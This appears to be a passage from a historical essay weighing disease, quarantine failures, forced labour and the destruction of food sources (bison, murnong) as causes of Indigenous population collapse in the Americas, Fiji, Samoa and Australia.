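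The main objection to this account is that early epidemics may have gone unrecorded. Columbus took several Taíno to Spain in 1493 to train them as interpreters. He wrote in a letter, which became known in the 1980s, that some of them died of smallpox around the time his second fleet left Cádiz. Noble David Cook thinks traces of live virus must have remained on board. He is more sceptical of the theory that pigs on the same fleet brought influenza, because early accounts of the sickness mention fever and exhaustion but no respiratory symptoms. He also thinks typhus would have spread poorly among the Taíno, who bathed often and wore little clothing for lice to live in.

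The settlers were certainly ill in the first years, and they probably infected some of the Taíno. But the fleet took more than five weeks to reach the Caribbean, so smallpox would have had to pass through several people on board or survive on their belongings. Livi Bacci also finds it odd that no friar, official or colonist mentioned a great epidemic before 1518, given how much they wrote about the Taíno dying. Ordinary infections among hungry, exhausted people seem more likely than an unrecorded smallpox epidemic, although we cannot rule out such an epidemic from the documents.

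Genetic evidence points to an even smaller population at contact. In 2021 the geneticist Daniel Fernandes and his colleagues analysed DNA from people who had lived in the Caribbean before Columbus. People in a small population are more closely related on average, so the researchers used the amount of DNA shared through recent common ancestors to estimate the effective population size. This is the size of an idealized, randomly mating population with the same degree of relatedness. They estimated at most about 8,000 for Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together. The actual population is always larger, but they thought it was unlikely to be more than ten times as large, or about 80,000.

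*Haplotype-based inference of recent effective population size in modern and ancient DNA* reanalyses Caribbean genomes by another method and reports roughly similar recent effective sizes for people from the south-east of what is now the Dominican Republic. It also reports signs that this population was divided into groups, which can make a population appear to have shrunk. The multiplier of ten is uncertain as well. The genetic estimate of 80,000 people for both islands is hard to reconcile with Las Casas's figure of 60,000 on Hispaniola alone in 1508, after fifteen years of heavy losses, so either his figure is too high or the genetic estimate is too low. Even if all 80,000 had lived on Hispaniola, about two-thirds of them would have been gone by 1514, before smallpox was recorded there.

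### Central Mexico: the epidemics of 1520, 1545 and 1576

In central Mexico, severe epidemics began within a year or so of the Spanish landing. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that the first smallpox epidemic killed 5 to 8 million people. The historian Francis Brooks has argued that it was only "a mild attack of smallpox", and that Franciscan writers created the story of a catastrophe. McCaa replied to him in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*.

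Two later epidemics were probably worse. Indigenous people called the disease cocoliztli, "pest" in Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. According to Acuna-Soto and colleagues, it killed 5 to 15 million people from 1545 to 1548, up to 80 per cent of the population, and another 2 to 2.5 million from 1576 to 1578, about half of those who remained. These totals depend on the high estimates of Mexico's population. If only 2.65 million people lived in central Mexico in 1568, as the tribute counts suggest, an epidemic that killed half of them would have killed about 1.3 million. The proportions are also estimates, but they depend less directly on the disputed population of 1519.

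Nobody has established what cocoliztli was. Francisco Hernández, the chief physician of New Spain, saw the 1576 outbreak and described high fever, a black tongue, swellings behind the ears and bleeding from the nose, eyes and mouth. Patients often died in three or four days, he wrote. Acuna-Soto and colleagues think these symptoms do not match any Old World disease then in Mexico. They also note that both epidemics struck the highlands but largely missed the hot coasts, whereas a European virus should have affected both regions. They suggest that cocoliztli was a haemorrhagic fever caused by a native virus that rodents carried.

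The rodent explanation depends partly on drought. Tree rings from Durango, in the north, indicate that both epidemics fell within that region's most severe and sustained drought in 600 years. Hungry rodents would have crowded around the remaining food and water and infected one another, then multiplied and spread into fields and houses when the rain returned. Similarly, in the south-western United States in 1993, deer mice became ten times as numerous after a long drought ended, and people caught a deadly hantavirus from them. The epidemic of 1545 began in a short wet spell during the long drought, which fits this explanation. However, nine of ten smaller cocoliztli epidemics began in dry years, which fits less neatly.

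Drought may have promoted disease in more ordinary ways. *Drought and Epidemic Typhus, Central Mexico, 1655–1918* reports that 19 of 22 later typhus epidemics also occurred during drought in east-central Mexico. Body lice spread epidemic typhus, so a boom in wild rodents cannot fully explain the link. Failed harvests, hunger and the crowding of migrants into towns could have made many infections deadlier, including cocoliztli, whatever caused it.

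In 2018 Åshild Vågene and her colleagues found a different candidate. They took DNA from the teeth of people buried in a cemetery at Teposcolula-Yucundaa, in southern Mexico, that historical documents link to the epidemic of 1545. Ten of the 24 people they tested there carried *Salmonella enterica* Paratyphi C, a bacterium that causes a fever similar to typhoid, and none of five people from earlier burials did. The bacterium was in Europe before Columbus sailed. *Pan-genome Analysis of Ancient and Modern Salmonella enterica Demonstrates Genomic Stability* describes its recovery from the 800-year-old skeleton of a young woman in Trondheim. *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona* reports a related strain in a Spanish soldier a century after the Mexican epidemic.

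The Mexican genomes show that people in one town had this infection in their blood, but not that it caused cocoliztli throughout the highlands. Paratyphi C can be fatal, but some people who carry it in their blood have no symptoms. The method detects DNA, so it would miss the RNA viruses that Acuna-Soto and colleagues suspect. A typhoid-like fever also usually lasts weeks, unlike the illness that Hernández described in 1576, and the cemetery gives no evidence about that later outbreak. Five earlier burials are too few to establish that the bacterium was absent before the Spaniards came. *A 3,000-year-old, basal S. enterica lineage from Bronze Age Xinjiang* cautiously describes the bacterium as a pathogen that "may have contributed" to the collapse.

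If Vågene's bacterium was responsible, an introduced disease caused the epidemic, as Crosby's theory predicts. But the bacterium spreads through contaminated food and water, so living conditions would have affected how many people caught it. If a native rodent virus was responsible, Spaniards should have been at least as susceptible as Indians, yet far more Indians died. Acuna-Soto and colleagues attribute the difference to work in infested fields and to the encomienda, under which colonists underfed and overworked Indian labourers. Africans suffered less than Indigenous people but more than Europeans, although Africans also came from the Old World. Poverty and forced labour fit that pattern better than differences in immunity do, but ancestry and living conditions overlapped too closely in the colony to separate their effects.

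Forced labour probably did less damage to the food supply in central Mexico than on Hispaniola. In 1570 New Spain had only about 20,000 Europeans and people of mixed descent, compared with more than 3 million Indians. Livi Bacci calculates that even if Mexican farmers had produced no surplus, the newcomers would have taken less than 4 per cent of what the rest of the population needed. He accepts that epidemics were the main cause of decline in most of the Americas, including Mexico. Demands for labour could still be severe in particular places. In 1607, for example, 15,000 Indians spent eleven months in inhuman conditions digging a drainage tunnel for Mexico City.

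Losses in the Mexican lowlands are also hard to explain by the great epidemics alone. Jones cites population declines ranging from 6.6 to 1 (85 per cent) on the high plateau to 47.8 to 1 (98 per cent) on the coast, yet cocoliztli largely spared the coast. Possible causes of the coastal decline include malaria and other lowland fevers, earlier epidemics and the disruption of small communities.

The DNA of living people also suggests a severe decline. *The Legacy of Infectious Disease Exposure on the Genomic Diversity* reports a study of 33 Indigenous people from southern Mexico. Their ancestors' effective population size fell from about 94,000 roughly a thousand years ago to about 4,800 around 1800, with the sharpest drop 375 to 400 years ago. The sample is small, so the margins of error are wide, and such data cannot distinguish epidemic deaths from a long shortage of births.

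### The Jemez of New Mexico: collapse under the missions

The Jemez, a Pueblo people of northern New Mexico, first met Spaniards in 1541, when soldiers from Francisco Vázquez de Coronado's expedition reached their villages. If brief contact had been enough to start a catastrophic epidemic, the Jemez population should have fallen soon afterwards.

The archaeologist Matthew Liebmann and his colleagues tested this in 2016. They mapped the ruins of 18 large villages with airborne lasers and used the volume of rubble to estimate how many people the buildings had housed. They also dated trees growing on the ruins, because trees could take root there only after people had left. They concluded that about 6,500 people still lived in the area in the 1620s, some eighty years after first contact, but that the population had fallen by about 87 per cent, to fewer than 900, by 1680.

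Fire records support the late date. In *Multiscale perspectives of fire, climate and humans in western North America* (2016), Swetnam, Farella, Liebmann and colleagues reconstructed fires in the Jemez Mountains from about 1300 onwards. Before the Pueblo Revolt of 1680, when the Pueblos drove the Spaniards out of New Mexico for twelve years, the forests had many small fires but few widespread ones. The researchers attribute this to dense settlement, since people started fires often but their use of the land kept the fires from spreading far. This pattern would probably have ended much earlier if most of the Jemez had died in the 1540s.

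Franciscan missionaries arrived in the 1620s and tried to move the Jemez out of their scattered villages and into mission towns. Livi Bacci notes that concentrating people like this helped epidemics spread faster elsewhere in Spanish America. Spaniards also took food and labour from the Pueblos, and Jones cites research that found the Pueblos suffered when drought and famine added to these demands.

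The Jemez kept their numbers for some eighty years after they met the Spaniards, then lost most of their people within sixty years of the missionaries' arrival. The study therefore counts against the idea that first contact by itself set off an unstoppable collapse. Smallpox and other infections still probably killed many of the Jemez after 1620, and the missions may have mattered chiefly because they brought regular contact with infected people. Rubble and trees also don't show whether people died or moved away, and some of the Jemez fled the missions.

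## Fiji in 1875 and Samoa in 1918: epidemics that quarantine could stop

Historians know which ships brought measles to Fiji in 1875 and influenza to Samoa in 1918, when they arrived, and which officials went aboard. They can therefore ask whether a different decision on the day each ship arrived would have kept the disease out. They can't ask this about smallpox on Hispaniola, because there is no surviving record of the ship or person that first carried it there.

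### HMS Dido and the meeting at Navuso

In October 1874 Cakobau, the most powerful chief in Fiji, joined other high chiefs in ceding the islands to Britain. He then visited Sydney as a guest of the governor of New South Wales and caught measles there. He was no longer infectious when the warship HMS Dido brought him home on 12 January 1875, but others in his party, including one of his sons, had fallen ill on the voyage. The ship's surgeon diagnosed measles and isolated the sick on board, according to research by the epidemiologist David Morens that Garnett summarizes in *Lesson for Modern Times*.

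Edgar Layard, who ran the provisional government, met the ship at Levuka, then the capital. The surgeon told him about the measles, but nobody raised the yellow flag that signalled quarantine, and the passengers went ashore. Over the following days, chiefs and villagers came from several districts to bring Cakobau food and pay their respects (Halter, Nicole and Subramani, *Epidemics in Fiji's history*, 2023).

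On 22 January Layard met nearly 70 chiefs from the mountains of the main island at Navuso, a village on the Rewa River, to explain what British rule would mean. The chiefs drank, feasted and exchanged gifts with his delegation, some of whom had measles, and then went home. Cliff and Haggett (1985), in *Spread of Measles*, find it hard to imagine a better way to spread the virus, since each gathering drew people from long distances and sent them back to villages where others were waiting for news. By early March all the chiefs who had been at Navuso were ill.

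Two more ships from Sydney landed passengers with measles on 26 January and in early February. The government gave its first warning on 12 February and adopted quarantine rules on 25 February, by which time the disease had reached every province. The colony therefore needed a rule that applied to every ship, because holding the Dido alone would not have protected Fiji.

### How many Fijians died

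The official estimate was at least 40,000 deaths in a population of 150,000, or 27 per cent. The demographer Norma McArthur later argued that only about 135,000 people had lived in Fiji before the epidemic. Local records generally suggest that about one person in five died, which would mean 27,000 of the 135,000. Cliff and Haggett think the true number of deaths lies between 27,000 and 40,000. A count in 1879 found about 112,000 Fijians, but this doesn't show which estimates are right, because both pairs leave roughly 110,000 survivors.

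Losses varied greatly between islands. Among Methodists in Fiji's eastern Lau group, 14 per cent died on Totoya and 76 per cent on Oneata. Many people starved or died of dysentery after measles had weakened them or their families. Measles also suppresses the immune system for some time after the illness. *Extreme mortality during a historical measles outbreak on Rotuma* (Cant, Shanks and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Rotuma's 1911 epidemic, deaths from measles with diarrhoea peaked later than deaths from measles alone.

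Nearly all the chiefs from the Navuso meeting may have died, but only 6 per cent of the Fijian police did. Shanks, in *Pacific Island Societies Destabilised by Infectious Diseases*, suggests that followers crowded around a sick chief and exposed him to more infections. He doubts that medical care explains the difference, since doctors had no antibiotics. But the police had regular food and nursing, and were presumably fit young men. Nursing also seems to have helped on the southern coast of Vanua Levu, where several villages worked with a settler family, the Henrys, and had no measles deaths.

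### What officials knew about measles

In June 1875 Lord Carnarvon, the Colonial Secretary, told the House of Lords it was "perfectly well known" that diseases with little effect on Europeans could devastate isolated peoples. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he cited the Faroe Islands, where measles returned in about 1846 after 65 years and infected everyone except people in isolated places and those who had caught it the first time. There had also been measles epidemics in the Pacific, in Hawaii in 1848 and Tahiti in 1854. Sydney had already used quarantine against the disease, imposing it on overseas ships when measles appeared there in 1828.

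The officers of the Dido seem not to have made the connection. In Hansard's *Fiji the epidemic questions*, the First Lord of the Admiralty said that they treated measles as a children's disease, and that he knew of no quarantine regulations in Fiji that would have made the yellow flag compulsory. He blamed the disaster largely on "ignorance rather than inattention or neglect" and held the colonial officials mainly responsible. Carnarvon thought the captain and surgeon had not given a full enough warning. The only penalty was a letter of disapproval.

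The *Fiji Times* argued in a July 1875 editorial, reprinted in *Measles in Fiji*, that anyone with experience of such peoples would have expected a plague, but that the government was too busy with the welcoming ceremonies. The editorial appeared after the deaths, when the danger was easier to see, but Layard had known that measles was on board, and people elsewhere in the empire had known what it could do.

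The colonists gained little from the epidemic. Levuka ran short of fresh food and plantation work stopped. The following year, mountain tribes who believed foreigners had brought the disease to take their land went to war with the government.

Once Fiji had a working quarantine, it kept large measles epidemics out for 28 years. In 1893 measles was spreading in Australia, New Zealand, Tonga and Samoa. Infected passengers reached Suva, Fiji's new capital, but officials isolated them and no large outbreak followed. Tonga lost perhaps 1,000 people that year, about a twentieth of its population. Measles finally spread across Fiji in 1903 and killed more than 2,000. Even without quarantine, a second epidemic would probably have been milder than the first, because most older Fijians were already immune.

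### The Talune in Western Samoa

New Zealand troops had occupied German Samoa (Western Samoa) since 1914. The Samoan Epidemic Commission (1919), a three-man inquiry set up by New Zealand's governor-general, reconstructed how influenza arrived there.

The steamer Talune left Auckland on 30 October 1918, during an influenza epidemic in the city. Influenza was not yet a notifiable disease in New Zealand, so the ship carried a clean bill of health, a certificate that its port of departure was free of notifiable disease. Health officers at Suva and then at Levuka found illness on board and quarantined the ship. But they let Fijian labourers unload cargo at Suva, and about 90 of these men stayed aboard for the rest of the voyage.

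When the Talune reached Apia, the Samoan capital, on 7 November, at least six passengers had influenza. The ship's captain told the port health officer, Captain Atkinson, about colds and seasickness but not about the quarantines. Atkinson was new to the work and had no instructions. The chief steward mentioned that nobody had been allowed ashore at Suva, but Atkinson assumed that the disease was in Suva, not on the ship. He advised one sick passenger to go home and promised to visit her later, but she died the next day. New Zealand had made influenza notifiable about two days before the ship arrived, but nobody radioed Samoa. Atkinson testified that he would have held the ship if he had known.

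Within a week there was an epidemic on Upolu, the main island, and it soon crossed to Savai'i. By 31 December it had killed 7,542 people, about a fifth of the Samoan population of 38,178. The Commission thought later deaths raised the total to around 8,500, or 22 per cent. The choice of a normal death rate hardly affects this estimate, because even at 40 deaths per 1,000 a year, only about 225 Samoans would have died in those eight weeks without the epidemic.

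The epidemic killed about 30 per cent of the men, 22 per cent of the women and 11 per cent of the children. Samoans had been through influenza epidemics before, so this was not a virgin-soil epidemic in the strict sense, although the 1918 strain was far deadlier than earlier ones. New Zealand had 25 times as many people but a similar number of deaths. Samoa's death rate was probably higher partly because so many people fell ill at the same time. At one girls' school, 103 of the 104 pupils caught influenza, and across the islands few people were well enough to fetch food or bury the dead.

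### American Samoa as a comparison

American Samoa, a group of smaller islands to the east, was about ten hours away by steamer. The two territories form a natural experiment because events rather than researchers exposed similar groups to different treatment. Their people shared a language and a way of life, and foreign military officers governed both territories.

| | Western Samoa | American Samoa |
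|---|---|---|
| Population | about 38,000 | about 8,000 |
| Government | New Zealand military administrator | US naval governor |
| First ship with influenza patients | Talune, 7 November | Sonoma, 3 November |
| Official warning beforehand | none | none |
| Health officer's response | let everyone land | quarantined the ship at the wharf |
| Influenza deaths | 7,542 by 31 December | none recorded |

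The Talune was more dangerous than the Sonoma. It carried several people in the early stages of influenza, whereas the Sonoma's two patients had pneumonia after influenza and may no longer have been infectious. American Samoa might have escaped infection that week even without a careful health officer.

The following weeks provide better evidence. While thousands of people were dying a short voyage away, Governor John Poyer required every vessel from Apia to wait five days before unloading cargo or mail. According to Retro Report's *American Samoa Dodged a Pandemic in 1918. Here's What We Learned*, he had a quarantine station that staff could open within two hours, and he enlisted the chiefs to patrol the shores for small boats. If a fifth of American Samoans had died, as in Western Samoa, the toll would have been about 1,600.

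Poyer had advantages in running a quarantine. He governed a fifth as many people, on fewer and smaller islands, and the chiefs cooperated with him. In Apia, by contrast, three departments worked under three different sets of port regulations, one of which listed influenza as a notifiable disease. These differences do not suggest that American Samoans were any less vulnerable to the virus.

Fiji had a quarantine in 1918 but enforced it badly. Two days after the Talune left Apia, 70 of the 85 Fijian labourers on board were ill. Officials quarantined them at Suva when they came home, but a newspaper reported that isolated Fijians were mixing with friends and relatives. Influenza then killed about 9,000 people in Fiji, 5 per cent of the population. That rate was much lower than Western Samoa's, so the death toll depended on more than whether the virus entered the country.

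The burdens of quarantine were small compared with these losses. The Commission estimated that taking the temperature of everyone on a ship like the Talune would have required one hour, although a single check can miss people who are incubating a disease. A five-day wait was more reliable but delayed trade and mail. Patrols also took up islanders' time.

### Logan and the American offer

On 20 November Poyer telegraphed the American consul in Apia to announce the five-day rule and asked the consul to let him know "if we can be of any service or assistance". Colonel Robert Logan, New Zealand's administrator, read the message but did not take up the offer.

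Logan told the Commission he had thought the offer concerned only Mrs Mitchell. He also said that an official offer should have come directly to him, according to the Thames Star's *Samoan Epidemic Commission* (1919). The Commission accepted that the telegram was ambiguous but concluded that he should have asked for help anyway, because Pago Pago, the American Samoan port, had at least three naval doctors and many trained orderlies.

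On 28 November Logan instead cut off wireless contact with Pago Pago. He said that his only fit operator needed rest and that these messages took an hour and a half a day. The operator testified that he worked six hours a day, had not complained, and spent about twenty minutes on the Pago Pago messages. The Commission believed that the quarantine on Apia's mail had angered Logan, and that he had either misunderstood the situation at the wireless station or acted in exasperation.

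American doctors could not have cured influenza, and they would have arrived at least two weeks after the Talune. They and their orderlies could still have organized food, water and nursing, so Logan's decision probably led to some deaths, though far fewer than the decision to let the passengers land. The Commission praised Logan for visiting villages, arranging food and burying the dead himself. But NZHistory, a New Zealand government website, quotes his view that the Samoans, "like children", would get over their resentment.

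### The inquiry and the apology

The Samoan Epidemic Commission concluded that New Zealand's health department, its defence department, or both had failed in their duty by not warning Samoa, and that medical men should have known how vulnerable island peoples were. It also found that the Talune's captain had failed in his duty by concealing the quarantines, and that Atkinson had failed in his by letting the ship's passengers land. The commission added that if someone had taken temperatures on 7 November, it would have been "criminal carelessness" for any qualified officer to pass the ship.

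The inquiry softened its criticism of officials by noting that New Zealand had been preoccupied with its own epidemic and that criticism is easy in hindsight. Because New Zealand was investigating its own administration, the criticisms are more persuasive than the excuses. The inquiry recommended that captains sign a health declaration and that only the Health Department issue bills of health.

Samoan anger over the epidemic fed opposition to New Zealand's rule, which lasted until independence in 1962. In June 2002 Prime Minister Helen Clark formally apologized in Apia for New Zealand's early administration of Samoa. She cited the decision to let the Talune dock, the shooting of unarmed demonstrators in 1929 and the banishment of Samoan leaders.

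### Islands and continents

Two territories are a small sample, but other places fit the same pattern. *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* lists four Pacific jurisdictions where strict quarantine delayed or prevented the arrival of influenza in 1918. All four had infections after they lifted it, though the delay seems to have reduced the harm. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* identifies the remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji as the only area of the South Pacific that the pandemic apparently never reached. Distance may have mattered more than quarantine there.

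Maritime quarantine failed in most countries that tried it in 1918. According to *Back to the Future*, these countries either acted after the virus had arrived or admitted people who had no symptoms yet, while Britain and South Africa dismissed the method as impractical. Australia kept the deadly second wave out until December, which suggests that a country's isolation mattered more than its size. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* notes that infections on a ship often ran their course during a long voyage. Authorities could also make ships anchor offshore.

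Quarantine could not have protected the Americas in the same way. Once smallpox was on the Mexican mainland, people could carry it from town to town without passing through a port. The Spaniards had come to conquer and settle, so isolating them for a few days would have achieved little. The people who most needed to keep infected ships out also did not control the harbours. In Fiji and Western Samoa, a colonial government controlled the harbours, and in both places an official had been told something was wrong before the passengers landed.

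## The Great Plains and southeastern Australia: the loss of Indigenous food sources

Colonists could also cause mass death by destroying a people's subsistence ecology (the animals, plants, water and land that directly fed them), even without attacking or infecting anyone. On the North American plains and in southeastern Australia, the destruction took as little as ten or twenty years, and people had few other places to find food because settlers and governments were taking control of the surrounding land.

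Commercial hunters killed game for distant buyers, who kept buying even as local people went hungry. Cattle and sheep ate plants that Indigenous people or the animals they hunted depended on, and hardened the soil with their hooves. Fences kept hunters out and blocked migrating animals. Farmers diverted streams to their crops, which dried out fishing places and gardens downstream. Indigenous people had regularly burned grassland, which brought up fresh grass for game and kept the ground open for edible plants, but settlers stopped them because the fires endangered livestock and buildings.

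Each loss made the others worse. A family that lost the roots it gathered in spring had to hunt more game, so the game ran out sooner. In a dry month, losing one waterhole could put all the food around it out of reach.

### The market for bison hides

*Buffalo Hunt* (Taylor 2011) puts the number of bison in North America in the sixteenth century at 25 to 30 million. Settlers took more than a hundred years to remove the animals east of the Mississippi. About 10 to 15 million remained around 1865, nearly all on the Great Plains, where fewer than 100 wild bison survived by the late 1880s. The web page *bison in decline* gives a figure of 835 for the whole United States.

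Estimates of early bison numbers are based on how many animals the grass could feed. *Bison Ecology and Bison Diplomacy* (Flores 1991) starts from the 1910 farm census, which recorded about 7 million cattle, horses and mules on the southern plains. Bison use that grassland about 18 per cent more efficiently than cattle do, so the same area could have fed roughly 8.3 million bison. This makes the popular figures of 60 or 100 million for the Great Plains very unlikely.

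Before 1871 traders mostly wanted robes, the thick coats of bison killed in midwinter. A hide taken in summer, or from the southern herd at any time of year, was almost worthless, and the meat spoiled before it reached a city. Then tanners in England and Germany found a cheap way to turn the hides into tough leather for boot soles and for the belts that drove factory machinery. A hunter could now make money from any bison in any season, and thousands of men soon joined the hunt or the trade around it.

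American trade statistics did not list bison hides separately, so Taylor estimated how many cattle hides the United States would normally have exported and treated the surplus as bison. He arrived at about 6 million hides between 1871 and 1883. Because hunters wasted so many hides, this implies that they killed almost 9 million bison. He then checked the estimate against British and French import records. While hunters were destroying the southern herd, the American share of raw hides imported by the two countries rose by almost 5 percentage points, from close to zero. Canada, where he found no sign that tanners knew the new method, had no such surge. The rise during the northern hunt was much smaller and could have been chance.

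Taylor also gives a simple model of how fast the herds could replace their losses. It assumes that the plains could feed 15 million bison and that a small herd grew by 20 per cent a year, with growth slowing as the herd got larger. A herd of *S* million then adds 0.2 × *S* × (1 − *S*/15) million animals a year. The most it can add is 750,000, at a size of 7.5 million. By one nineteenth-century estimate, people killed fewer than 500,000 a year before 1870, which the herd could replace. The hide trade added an average of about 690,000 kills a year. If the earlier killing had continued as well, the total would have been nearly 1.2 million, and the herd would have fallen further behind every year, since 3 million bison add only 480,000.

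Prices did not slow the hunt. Even in 1875, when exports of bison hides passed a million, they made up only 3 or 4 per cent of the world's hide exports, and buyers could easily use cattle hides instead. The price therefore did not fall when bison hides were plentiful, or rise and alert anyone when they became scarce. Nobody owned the herds, and no government effectively limited the killing. The southern herd was gone by 1879 and the northern one by about 1883.

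In August 1872 the London *Times* reported that if the hide trade continued, the bison herds would last only a few years. Most settlers and Indigenous people, however, seem to have expected a slower decline. In the late 1860s several Plains nations had given up large areas of land in treaties that promised to protect their hunting, but the United States did not keep hide hunters out.

### The Army's part in the slaughter

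The historian David Smits argued in 1994 that the US Army deliberately helped destroy the bison to force the Plains nations onto reservations. Generals Sherman and Sheridan spoke of the benefits of losing the herds. In 1873 Columbus Delano, the Secretary of the Interior, wrote that he "would not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo", because it would make Indians depend on farming. The following year Congress passed a bill to restrict the hunt, but President Grant let it lapse unsigned. Soldiers shot bison for food, sport and target practice, and the National Park Service states that the Army gave hide hunters free ammunition.

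Taylor doubts that the Army drove the bison slaughter. Nobody has found a secret order, and the documented killings by soldiers were of tens or hundreds of animals at a time, whereas the hide trade killed millions. The timing also suggests that the hide market was responsible. The Union Pacific Railroad had crossed bison country by 1867, and the Army was already fighting Plains nations, but the great slaughter began only when the hides became valuable.

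Taylor finds the case for complicity much stronger. The government limited the killing of fur seals on Alaska's Pribilof Islands to 100,000 a year, so it knew how to protect a species. Policing all of the plains would have been very hard, but he points out that officials could have taxed the hides at the ports. He can't tell whether they failed to act out of policy or ignorance. Delano's words suggest that for some of them it was policy, and that they wanted hunger, or at least the threat of it, as a means of control, which is different from wanting people to die.

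The case for a larger military role is strongest for the northern bison herd. Hide exports from the north were only about a tenth of those from the south, and *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2023) suggests that soldiers killed many of the northern animals without selling the hides. But the herd was already depleted. As early as 1850, traders were shipping 200,000 to 300,000 robes a year down the Missouri River.

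Other historians date the bison's decline to well before the hide hunters. Flores found that the Comanches and their neighbours were regularly going hungry by about 1850. Droughts of more than five years struck the plains four times in the nineteenth century. *That Flores article*, a mailing-list post about his work, reports his estimate that the Cheyennes of the 1850s were killing twice as many bison as they needed for food. They sold the extra robes, and they preferred to kill cows, whose hides were easier to work. Isenberg (2000), in *The Destruction of the Bison*, likewise attributes much of the decline to drought, cold, predators and competing grazers. An article in The New York Review of Books adds that Indian horses and emigrants' livestock pushed bison out of the river valleys.

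So there were probably fewer bison in 1870 than in 1800, but that does not explain how the remaining millions disappeared in a dozen years. In Canada, though, the older pressures may have been enough to destroy the herd, which was much smaller and was gone by 1879, before American hide hunters moved north. First Nations and Métis hunters (the Métis are a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent) had been killing bison for their own food, for robes and for pemmican, a preserved mixture of dried meat, fat and berries. In the 1860s the Hudson's Bay Company, a British fur-trading firm, wanted more than 100 tons of pemmican a year to feed its workers.

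### Measuring the harm

Feir and colleagues, who are economists, compared nations that had lived mainly on bison with nations that never had. They counted a nation as exposed to the slaughter if its homeland overlapped the bison's range in 1870 and if anthropologists listed bison among its main foods. The second condition matters because some people in bison country, such as the Mandan of what is now North Dakota, lived mostly by farming.

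Between 1889 and 1903 the anthropologist Franz Boas and his assistants measured the heights of thousands of Native Americans. Children who go hungry or are often ill grow up shorter, so height is a rough record of childhood conditions. The economists used a method called difference-in-differences. For the nations that relied on bison, they calculated the change in average height between people born before and after the bison disappeared, then subtracted the change over the same years in the other nations. This removes the effect of permanent differences between nations and of anything that affected all of them equally. They divided the birth years at 1886, three years after the last herds, because pemmican keeps for about three years.

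| Outcome | Bison-reliant nations compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Adult height, born before 1870 | about 2.7 cm taller |
| Change in height for people born after 1886 | 2 to 3 cm greater decline |
| Children who had died, mothers born after the slaughter began (1900 census) | 15.5 more per 100 born |
| Working-age men reporting an occupation (1900 census) | 19 percentage points fewer |
| Income per person on reservations, 1945–2019 | about 25 per cent lower |

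The bison nations had been among the tallest people in the world, and their children lost that entire height advantage. The true effect may be larger, because Boas could measure only survivors and the most undernourished children had probably died. Heights in the two groups had followed similar paths before 1871, which supports the comparison. But Boas's sample was not random, and the economists' estimates of the decline by five-year birth cohort were fairly imprecise.

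The evidence on child deaths comes from a single census, so the same method can't remove older differences between the nations. Feir and colleagues adjusted for many of these, including geography, wars, land cessions, railways and settler density. But defeat and confinement on reservations came in the same years as the loss of the herds, and no adjustment can fully separate their effects. The comparison nations were colonized too, so the 15.5 deaths are in addition to any that colonization caused among their children. Calculating total excess deaths from this figure would also require the number of children born.

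The income gap did not narrow between 1945 and 2019. It is about $3,100 a year in 2010 dollars, on reservations where the average income was less than $12,000. Feir and colleagues point to the lack of ways to start again, as differences in farmland, federal land policy and self-government do not account for the gap. People generally needed an official's permission to leave a reservation, and officials pushed them into farming even where ranching would have suited them better. Few banks opened nearby. Bison nations with better access to credit around 1870 later recovered more of what they had lost.

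### Rations after the herds had gone

By the early 1880s many Plains people depended on government food, which was often late or insufficient. Feir and colleagues describe communities eating horses, mules, spoiled food and old clothing. On the Blackfeet reservation in Montana, hunters found almost no bison in 1883. Congress had cut the money for rations, and supplies were far too small for the winter. Perhaps 600 people died in 1883 and 1884, about a quarter of those on the reservation. According to Blackfeet accounts, a man named Almost-a-Dog cut a notch in a stick for each death and reached 555.

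The food shortage there seems to have resulted mainly from neglect and cost-cutting. On the Canadian prairie, officials also used food to pressure Indigenous people. In *Clearing the Plains* (2013), the historian James Daschuk describes how John A. Macdonald's government withheld rations from Cree and other bands until they moved onto reserves. Treaty 6, signed in 1876, had promised help in a famine. The Cree leader Big Bear held out six years for better terms, but he signed in December 1882, when his followers were starving. Officials also made able-bodied people work for rations, and Daschuk reports that food sometimes rotted in government stores while people nearby went hungry.

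Macdonald told Parliament in 1882 that his agents were "refusing food until the Indians are on the verge of starvation" to save money. He was defending himself against opposition politicians who thought he was spending too much on relief, so his rivals might not have been more generous. His government did feed many people, and it did not cause the bison's disappearance. But it knew that people were starving, had food it could have given them, and used their hunger to carry out its policy.

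Most of the deaths Daschuk describes came from disease, above all tuberculosis. The infection was present on the plains before the bison vanished, but it became far deadlier when underfed people were living close together in poor housing on the reserves.

### Sheep and murnong in southeastern Australia

Graziers began landing sheep in what is now Victoria in the mid-1830s to produce wool for British mills, and by 1851 there were about six million sheep. The best grazing land was also where Aboriginal women dug murnong, or yam daisy, a small plant with a sweet, starchy root that was a staple food across much of the region. Digging loosened the soil and thinned the plants, which helped the next crop. In 1841 George Augustus Robinson, the official responsible for protecting Aboriginal people in the district, watched women gathering murnong across a plain as far as he could see.

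Sheep ate the leaves of murnong and then the roots. Edward Curr, a squatter (a grazier who occupied Crown land), recalled that his sheep learned to dig up murnong with their noses and largely lived on it for their first year. Sheep's hooves packed down the soil, which made it harder for the remaining plants to spread. Squatters also discouraged the burning that had kept the grassland open. Nobody had set out to remove murnong, but within a few years it had become scarce over much of the grazed country.

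Flocks also crowded around waterholes, broke down the banks, fouled the water and ate the edible reeds. Squatters built their huts near permanent water and often drove Aboriginal people away from it. Kangaroos declined where settlers hunted them with dogs, so Aboriginal people lost meat and vegetables at about the same time.

Hungry people then killed sheep, which were now the most plentiful food on their land. Squatters sent out armed parties to recover the animals and punish the thieves. In March 1840, near the present town of Coleraine, the Whyte brothers and their employees pursued a group of Jardwadjali people for taking sheep and shot dozens of them. Aboriginal people sometimes killed or maimed far more sheep than they could eat, which suggests that they also wanted to drive the squatters out.

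The historian Richard Broome estimates that about 10,000 Aboriginal people lived in Victoria in 1835. By 1853 there were about 1,900. The historian Beverley Nance estimated that Europeans killed about 400 Aboriginal people in that period, while Broome puts the figure nearer 1,000. On these estimates, direct killing accounts for 5 to 12 per cent of the decline. The true share may be higher, because killers had good reason to hide massacres and survivors had reason to fear talking about them.

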